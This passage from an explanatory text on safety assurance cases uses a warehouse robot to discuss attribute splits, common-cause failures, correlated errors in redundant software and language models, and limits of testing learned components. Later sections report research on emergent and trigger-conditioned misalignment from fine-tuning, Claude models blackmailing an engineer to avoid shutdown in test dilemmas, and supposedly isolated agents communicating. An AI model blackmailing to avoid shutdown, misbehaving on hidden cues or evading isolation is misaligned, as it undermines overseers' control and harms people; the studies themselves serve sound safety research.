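### Deciding what "trustworthy" includes

An attribute split divides the claim itself. "The robot is trustworthy" might become separate claims that the robot is safe, secure, reliable and fair. Rushby's example is security, which people commonly divide into confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (they can't alter it) and availability (authorised people can use the system when they need it).

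People may discover a missing hazard when the robot strikes someone, but no test of the robot can settle whether an attribute is missing, because that depends on what people want "trustworthy" to mean. Suppose the robot is safe, secure, reliable and fair, but it films staff all day and a manager watches the recordings. Anyone who calls it untrustworthy is in effect proposing to add privacy to the list. The split therefore partly defines the parent claim, and whether the list is complete is partly a matter of agreement.

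Different groups choose different attributes. Varadarajan and colleagues organise a case for drone software around three "overarching properties": intent, correctness and acceptability. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness, while an aerospace report on machine learning also makes recommendations about interpretability and run-time assurance.

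A list of attributes can be inadequate even if people agree on it. If a manufacturer leaves privacy out of its definition, the claim may be true but mean less than buyers think. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues address this by replacing "the system has this property" with "the system meets these requirements". They add a side-claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid, so that they capture the property people care about. For the robot, the author could support this side-claim with a record of what staff, the buyer and the regulator each asked for. Agreement also can't settle the items under each attribute, such as the ways the robot might strike someone under "safe", because those are matters of fact.

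### Security as a condition of safety

Even an agreed list can mislead if its items overlap. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee over the internet through its entertainment system. They cut its transmission while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and later disabled its brakes at low speed. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Ordinary brake tests could all have been accurate, but only for a car that nobody except the driver controlled.

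Safety evidence nearly always assumes that the system runs the tested software and takes commands only from authorized people. If an intruder breaks that assumption, the evidence no longer supports the safety claim. The security claim is therefore partly a support for the safety claim rather than a separate claim at the same level. An assessor who assigns probabilities to the two claims has to estimate how likely the system is to be safe given that it is secure.

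For the robot, the author could move integrity and availability into the safety branch and leave the confidentiality of staff records in its own branch. Aviation has separate standards for safety and security, but regulators connect the two. Rushby notes that the certification requirements for the Boeing 787 included a special condition on protecting its systems and data networks.

### When attributes conflict

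Meeting one attribute can also make another harder to meet, even when both concern safety. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed, and a car that brakes for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues therefore set limits on both errors, and note that developers often have to trade one measure of performance against another.

A conflict between security and safety contributed to the loss of Germanwings Flight 9525 on 24 March 2015. The co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had fitted stronger cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. The lock let someone inside refuse entry even to a person who knew the emergency code, which protected pilots from hijackers but also kept the captain from the controls. If one team had argued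 that intruders could not enter the cockpit and another that a second pilot could always take over, the lock would have made the second claim false.

The robot's wireless link could cause a similar problem. Suppose security engineers want to stop outsiders from sending the planner false reports. They make the detector sign its messages digitally and program the planner to ignore any sender for 60 s after three bad signatures. Then interference garbles three of the detector's messages, and the planner locks the detector out. Because the planner receives no reports of people, it treats the way as clear, and at 2 m/s the robot can travel 120 m without stopping for anyone. Outsiders still can't send the planner false reports, but the subclaim that the stopping function is available whenever the robot moves is now false. The safety engineers may not notice if they tested the stopping function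 before the security engineers added the lock-out.

One fix is to make the planner brake whenever it has received nothing from the detector for 0.2 s. The robot travels 0.4 m in that time, 0.6 m while the planner and brake respond, and 1 m while braking, so it still stops within 4 m. But then anyone who can jam the link can stop the robot, perhaps in front of a fire exit. The two teams have to agree on a rule and then repeat both sets of tests with that rule in place.

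## Shared causes of failure

A shared cause is one event or flaw that makes several parts, or several subclaims, fail together. For example, a jammed wireless link stops every device that depends on it from communicating over it. The effect of a shared cause on an assurance case depends on whether the parent claim needs all of its subclaims to be true or only some of them.

The robot's component split needs every subclaim to be true. A low battery may make the planner react late and weaken the brake, which would make two subclaims false at once. The step is still sound, because soundness only requires the conclusion to follow when every subclaim is true. A shared cause can even make it more likely that all the subclaims are true. If three subclaims each have an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If a single event accounts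 for all the failures, the chance is only 1%. However, the failures then happen together, and the robot may not cope with the combination, as with excessive speed on a wet floor.

Suppose engineers add a second detector for redundancy, and the robot brakes if either one reports a person. Tests show that each detector misses one person in 1,000. The author multiplies 0.001 by 0.001 and concludes that both miss the same person only once in a million. This multiplication is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. Independence is therefore part of the side-claim. Without it, the two subclaims allow any joint rate from zero to one in 1,000, with the upper limit reached if both detectors always miss the same people. If the misses share a cause, the step is unsound even though both test reports are accurate.

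### The beta-factor model

Engineers often allow for shared causes with a single number, β, which is the proportion of a part's failures that also disable its backups. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists typical causes, including vibration, temperature, contaminants and improper maintenance. If each detector misses a proportion *p* of people, the probability that both miss the same person is

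β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. With β at 5%, the sum is 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051, or about one in 20,000. This is about 50 times the rate for independent misses. Even a β of 0.1% would double the independent rate.

Nearly all the joint misses come from the first term, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every detector at once, so a third detector would hardly help. This assumption can be too pessimistic, since a forklift might knock out two detectors and leave the third working. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a refinement that adds a factor for the voting arrangement, such as whether the system needs one or two of its three parts to work.

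Engineers can estimate β using the tables in part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000), a general standard for electronic safety systems. They score their answers to questions about matters such as design and operation, then convert the score into a value for β. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* also draws on operating experience. IEC's method is for hardware. Two copies of the same detection software respond to the same image in the same way, so β is 100% for flaws in that software.

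### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Using two different programs avoids exact duplication, but they may still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what this does to redundancy. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two programs chosen independently both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

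E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program, so E[θ]² is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. When difficulty varies, pairs of programs therefore fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts.

In the warehouse, suppose that 1% of scenes are hard, perhaps because the aisle is dim, and that each detector misses 10% of the people in hard scenes and nobody elsewhere. Each detector still misses 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one person in 1,000. Both miss the same person with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent misses. Neither detector influences the other, but the first misses people only in hard scenes, where the second has a 10% chance of missing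 them, compared with 0.1% overall.

Eckhardt and Lee also considered systems that take a majority vote. In one example, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the system must fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under the model 17 are needed. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they invented a plausible distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. They also showed that voting can make failure more likely. On an input where 60% of programs fail, a majority of three fails about 65% of the time.

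These results are averages over randomly chosen programs, and a particular pair can do better. If a camera misses people only in dim light and a laser scanner misses them only in dusty air, both can miss the same person only when the light is dim and the air is dusty. Designers who want real redundancy therefore have a reason to choose detectors that fail under different conditions.

### An experiment with 27 programs

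In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them together and uses the majority's output. Supporters argued that separate teams would rarely make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference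 program.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of these inputs, eight programs failed.

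One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at an end of the line and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Copying between classmates is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because they involved programs from both universities.

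Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous method would have eliminated most of the faults. They also cited a later UCLA study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

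*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that the UCLA study counted identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed independently. Different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. The published failure rates from earlier UCLA experiments were higher than those in the 1986 experiment. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence after analysing 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's.

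The reply makes careless programming an unconvincing explanation for the result, but it doesn't show how strongly failures would overlap among professionals building a large system. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for the average single program. But multiplying the individual failure rates would have predicted only about one per million, so an author who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

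### Programs written by AI

Hiring several teams to write versions of a program is expensive, but AI can write many versions cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 AI models in five coding tools and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would have been expected in a million inputs, but Ron and colleagues observed 429.

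Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Changing the language or the coding tool did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

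Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the approach is useful. But the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program caused more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would be about 173. Much of the gain came from outvoting it, and better testing might also have removed it.

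*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that 12 models wrote for 224 programming problems. Taking a vote among five programs that had passed basic tests raised the proportion of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which is where a backup program is most likely to be needed.

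### Mistakes that language models share

Language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes may overlap more.

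Some wrong answers may be easy mistakes to make, whatever the models have in common. The cause makes little difference to an assurance case, since Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that hard inputs are enough to stop failures from being independent.

The effect of shared errors depends on how the system combines the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell which one without knowing the answer. The robot, by contrast, brakes if either detector reports a person, so only one has to detect the person, but it also stops for either one's false alarms.

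For numerical estimates, a formula shows how little extra models may add. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, with correlation *r* between each pair, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.59 between single answers from different models, so 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.59 ≈ 1.7. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the same formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people are worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

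Panels that vote have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models judging other models' work are worth about 2.2 independent votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026), the closest comparison to the robot's detectors, reports that 17 models that answer questions about images are worth fewer than three independent voters.

These figures come from correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often every model fails at once. For example, suppose three very poor detectors each miss half of all people, and both detectors in any pair miss a quarter. The figures for pairs would be the same whether all three missed the same quarter of people or there was nobody whom all three missed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found 17, or 5.2%, that every model got wrong. A statistical model fitted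 to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, an author who claims that at least one model will notice a problem should measure how often all of them miss it.

Some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tries to predict which pairs will fail together by joining two models' answers to the same prompt and measuring how well the text compresses, since shared patterns make it compress further. After a correction for chance, shared errors were still about half as common among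 the least similar pairs as among the most similar. An author choosing two models should therefore test how often they fail together, rather than assume that models from different companies will fail differently.

### Looking for shared causes

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, lets designers divide a safety requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a less demanding level. This requires "sufficiently independent elements", as Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* explains. Engineers check for independence with a dependent failure analysis, which UL's *Functional safety analysis* divides into two categories. In a common cause failure, one event disables several elements, as when two detectors share a power supply that fails. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail, as when a faulty detector floods the network with messages and the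 other detector's messages can't get through.

Analysts check whether each possible cause on a list could affect both elements. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source car software project, includes shared resources such as software libraries and tells users to add any causes it lacks. Analyses of common causes, including those that use IEC 61508's β, distinguish root causes from coupling factors. If two detectors in the same cabinet fail from overheating, the overheating is the root cause and the shared cabinet is the coupling factor. Engineers can address the root cause by improving the cooling, or the coupling factor by moving one detector.

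This search can miss a cause that nobody put on the list. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The scope of the analysis can also exclude a cause. ISO (2018) states that the part of ISO 26262 on dependent failures does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is faulty. A detector that misses a person in a dim aisle may have no fault in this sense. Two detectors with separate power supplies, processors and cables could pass the analysis and both miss a worker in dark overalls because their suppliers trained them on the same images.

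Engineers can look for this directly by running both detectors on the same scenes and counting joint misses. If each misses one person in 1,000, they should expect the following results from a test with 100,000 people:

| How the misses are related | Rate of joint misses | Expected joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| 5% have a shared cause | About 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
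| All occur in the hardest 1% of scenes | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Both detectors always miss the same people | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

Each person should count only once, because a detector that misses someone in one image is likely to miss them in the next. Two joint misses would be strong evidence against independence. But a test with no joint misses would only show, with 95% confidence, that the joint rate is below about three in 100,000, which is 30 times the claimed rate of one in a million. Supporting the claimed rate would take about three million people without a joint miss, and that test would support the parent claim directly, without assuming independence.

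Such a test is impossible for the most critical systems. In commercial aviation, the target for critical failures is often no more than one in a billion hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at failure rates this low, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

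## Systems built on learned models

Independence can fail within a single detector as well as between two. Suppose the robot's detector examines four camera frames a second and misses a standing person in 1% of them. At 2 m/s the robot moves 0.5 m between frames, and it needs 2 m to stop. If the first frame comes 4 m from the person, the detector has five frames in which to see them in time, at 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2 m. If it misses the person in all five, the next frame comes at 1.5 m. The robot then travels 1 m while reacting, brakes at 2 m/s² over the remaining 0.5 m and hits the person at √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 m/s.

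If the misses are independent, five in a row have a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so misses tend to come in runs. If all the misses come from 1% of scenes, and the detector misses every frame in those scenes, the probability is 1%. Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. For a robot that approaches a standing person 100 times a day, the difference is enormous:

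| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Probability of five misses in a row | How often the robot strikes someone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion | Once in about 270,000 years |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 | Every 16 days |
| 90% | About 1 in 150 | Every day and a half |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | Every day |

The subclaim "the detector misses no more than 1% of frames" is true in every row, so it does not entail that the robot strikes nobody. The author needs a subclaim about consecutive misses instead.

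Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, measured how many consecutive missed detections it takes for a self-driving car to crash. They ran the car's real software in a simulator, with a stationary vehicle ahead, and deleted the detector's reports of that vehicle from a set number of consecutive frames. They ran 100 simulations for each number. With 23 missing frames the car never collided, with 24 it collided in 17% of simulations, and with 27 it collided every time. Part of this tolerance comes from the tracker, a program that keeps an object in memory for nine frames after the detector stops reporting it.

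The limit depends on the car's speed, brakes and tracker as well as the detector, so a detector that is good enough for one vehicle could be dangerous in another. The figure of 23 is also uncertain, because 100 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

### What a component split needs from each part

A claim about a part can support a claim about the robot only if the part has a specification that states what it should do with every input it may receive. The part also needs a stable boundary, so that engineers can change the behaviour one subclaim covers without disturbing the behaviour another covers. Finally, the part must behave the same way where people will use it as it does in tests.

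The brake comes close to meeting all three conditions. Its specification fits on one line, new brake pads don't affect the camera, and the brake slows the robot about as hard in the hall as on a test track with the same floor.

The detector has no comparable specification. "Report a person whenever there is one in the frame" describes the goal, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a person. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* that if engineers could fully specify a component's ideal behaviour, they could use the specification as the program instead of training one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider such specifications typically infeasible for deep neural networks, because inputs such as images vary in so many ways and engineers can't inspect a network's logic as they would an ordinary program's. Even the reason for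 a particular miss may be hard to state, since it may lie in the background rather than in the person.

Engineers who hope to split the network itself into parts and make claims about each one can't count on having a list of those parts soon. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a research team at the AI company Anthropic long had the main aim of decomposing networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year the team has moved towards work with more immediate uses, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. This doesn't mean the original aim is impossible.

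### Emergent misalignment

A language model has no obvious internal boundary between subjects. It uses the same parameters to write code and answer medical questions, and training on either task can change how it does both.

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 how far such a change can spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for Python code with an answer that had a security flaw and did not mention it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions or offered dangerous medical advice, though none of the examples contained anything of the kind. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that the behaviour appeared without anyone training the model to produce it.

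Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same flawed code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set produced broad misbehaviour in their tests, so the flawed code alone could not explain the result. They suggested that the assistant's implied intentions made the difference, since giving someone flawed code is not malicious if they asked for it.

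The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes similar experiments in which incorrect advice in any of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, made GPT-4o misbehave more broadly. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch by reading the training data.

Suppose the warehouse adds a language-model assistant that writes small programs for the robots and answers questions about lifting and about cleaning chemicals. The author splits "the assistant gives safe answers" into one subclaim per topic, and tests support all three. Engineers then fine-tune the assistant on the company's old programs, some of which have security flaws. As with the updated detector, the earlier test results no longer apply, so the author has to repeat the tests for every topic, including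 chemicals, which the engineers had no reason to think about.

### Misbehaviour that the usual tests miss

Repeating the tests may not be enough. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of the flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations, which a developer might create by accident. They then asked the models each of eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both in the usual way and with an added instruction to format the answer as text in a Python program. Other AI models judged the answers.

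| Model | Flawed code in the mixture | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | Misaligned answers with the Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The format instruction is harmless, but its resemblance to the flawed examples was enough to trigger the misbehaviour. Other harmless cues can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, the model gave no misaligned answers. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

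A split by topic would therefore have to cover each topic in every format and setting that might act as a cue. Combined hazards pose a similar problem, but engineers can at least name hazards such as a wet floor and dim light. Cues are harder to list because they don't reliably follow meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of these models later showed the unwanted behaviour when instructed never to do this, and also when given unrelated instructions that shared only a few words with the original.

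Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and the models are now old. The size of the effect also varies between models. After training on the set in which users asked for flawed code for legitimate reasons, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question resembled the training requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what another model would do, but the results are still counterexamples to the inference from "the model passes the usual tests on every topic" to "the model behaves well".

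Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirm that the misbehaviour is broad but affects some questions far more than others. They could partly predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity, measured before the narrow fine-tuning. If this method becomes reliable, developers could use it to test the most vulnerable questions first.

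### Splits by training stage

Developers train a language model in stages: pre-training on a huge collection of text, fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. An author might write a subclaim for each stage, and may be tempted to argue that the last stage removes any harm done by the earlier ones.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a simple version of that argument. They trained models on flawed code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After all 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. With the Python format the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%. The later training removed most of the problem, but testing with only the usual questions would have made the repair look more complete than it was.

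An earlier training stage can also change what a model learns from a later one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI model should behave, in an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Two models trained on different documents could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. The claim "this fine-tuning data teaches good values" therefore depends on the earlier stages too, and a reviewer can't check it by reading the data. The claim has to cover the whole sequence of stages and be supported by tests of the final model.

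### When safety training carries over

Training on one subject can affect a model's behaviour on others, so good behaviour might spread as well as bad. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated when good behaviour spreads. The company's Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with control of a company's email could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

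To remedy this, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. They also tried a less direct approach, training it on examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
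| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows have the same score but don't provide the same evidence. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although its training looked much less like the test. An author who cited only the 1% could not tell whether a model had improved in general or only on this kind of test. Direct training can even make a safety case worse, because it lowers the score that would have revealed the problem while leaving much of the problem in place.

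The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. The statement "We trained the model on ethical advice" would have been true with or without this step, but without it the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from a gap in coverage. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, and very little involved using tools such as email. A complete list of safety topics could still have missed this gap, because the missing cases differed in how the model was working, not in their topic. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations made the models improve somewhat faster on the test dilemmas, even though no conversation required a tool.

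These experiments involved a few older models from one company, which was studying its own products. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited number of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. In December 2026 Lindsey gave a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's general experience, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since good behaviour can spread far beyond the training examples, but developers can't assume that it has. If an author relies on this spread to cover a topic that nobody trained for, it needs its own subclaim, supported by tests that the developers did not use to design the training.

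### Agents that are safe only apart

Many AI systems consist of several agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with tools. Splitting a safety claim about such a system by agent and testing each one does not show that the group is safe. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, using an example with only three capabilities.

For the warehouse, let *u*₁ be knowing the maintenance code that removes a robot's speed limit, and let *u*₂ be the ability to send codes to the robots. The forbidden capability, *f*, is removing the speed limit. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. For any set of capabilities *A*, let cl(*A*) be *A* plus everything the rules allow someone with those capabilities to gain. A set *A* is safe if cl(*A*) does not contain *f*.

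One agent has only *u*₁. The rule also needs *u*₂, so cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and this agent is safe. Another agent has only *u*₂, and it is also safe because cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}. But if they combine their capabilities, the rule applies and cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}. The pair can remove the speed limit, even though the subclaim "this agent cannot remove the speed limit by itself" is true of each agent.

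The secret bit that leaked only when someone compared two outputs followed the same pattern. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this phenomenon for decades, looking at how attackers combine privileges that are harmless separately.

The split by agent does work if every rule needs only one capability. Anything two agents can gain together then comes from a chain of single steps that starts with one capability. The agent that has that capability could follow the chain alone, so if neither agent can reach anything forbidden alone, the pair can't either.

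But rules with several requirements seem to be common. Spera looked at 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step with a joint requirement. The figure counts these steps whether or not they are unsafe, so it includes cases like an agent that needs both flight prices and hotel prices before it can work out the cheapest trip. An automated rule identified the joint requirements, and people checked about a tenth of the records by hand, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Even so, an author who assumes that every rule in a system has a single requirement would need evidence for it.

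A better subclaim is that the combined capabilities of all the agents are safe. A computer can check this quickly by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If the combined set is safe, so is every smaller group, because having fewer capabilities never allows anyone to reach more. (Another of Spera's theorems, that added capabilities bring diminishing returns, fails on the three-capability example. Starting from nothing, *u*₁ adds one capability and *u*₂ adds one, but both together add three. The argument here does not depend on that theorem.)

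The check can miss problems if the list of capabilities and rules is incomplete or wrong, and a language model that can write its own programs may have capabilities that nobody has listed. The check may also be too strict, since two agents that can't communicate can't combine their capabilities. The author could then argue that the agents are isolated, but this further subclaim may be false. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had communicated with one another.

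Agents can also get in each other's way without combining anything. Altmann and colleagues simulated two agents that had to pass through the same door in opposite directions. Each took the shortest path, which would have worked in an empty building, but they arrived at the same moment and neither could get through. This happened both with agents that planned their routes and with agents that had learned them separately, as robots from two manufacturers might. Altmann and colleagues built the example to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often real robots would get stuck. An assurance case that relies on the claim "each robot reaches its destination when alone" needs a side-claim about what happens when two robots need the same space.

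### What engineers can show about a learned part

Some useful claims hold regardless of what a network has learned. A typical detector does the same calculations for every frame, so engineers can establish an upper bound on its response time much as they would for ordinary software. If a separate controller never lets the wheels exceed 2 m/s, the robot stays within that limit whatever the planner commands. But these claims cover only timing and speed, and the robot also has to detect the person.

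Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose a way to support that claim without a specification for the network. They start with the collision and work backwards through the planner and the tracker, which are ordinary programs that engineers can analyse, to find the patterns of misses that could cause it. For their car, the dangerous pattern was 24 or more missed frames out of 56, whether or not the misses were consecutive. Testers then measure how often the detector produces this pattern in each set of conditions, such as a type of weather and road, without needing to know why it misses anything. They weight each result by how often those conditions occur.

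For the robot, the dangerous pattern is five misses in a row as it approaches a person. Suppose that 95% of approaches are in bright aisles, where the pattern occurs once in 100,000 approaches, and 5% are in dim aisles, where it occurs once in 1,000. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00006

or about one in 17,000 approaches. At 100 approaches a day, the robot would strike someone about every five and a half months. The calculation also shows the engineers where to start, because more than 80% of the risk comes from the dim aisles. If winter raises the share of dim approaches to 20%, they can recalculate without new tests and find that the rate has risen to about one in 4,800.

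This split by condition is sound and does not assume that frames are independent. Its main limitation is the amount of testing it requires. To support a rate of one in 1,000 in dim aisles with 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 approaches in which the dangerous pattern never occurs. A rate of one in 100,000 in bright aisles takes about 300,000 such approaches. Testers have to repeat this work for each new version of the detector. The list of conditions must also be complete. If staff start wearing reflective vests that confuse the camera, neither rate applies to them.

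For language models, the best evidence of this kind concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Results like these could reasonably support a subclaim such as "the model rarely deceives users in situations like those in the tests".

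Even ten well-supported subclaims would cover only ten known failures. The warehouse team can walk through the hall and list its aisles, lights and floors, and that list will change slowly. Nobody can list everything that people might ask a language model to do, or all the details in a request that might change how it responds.

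## Repairing a split that falls short

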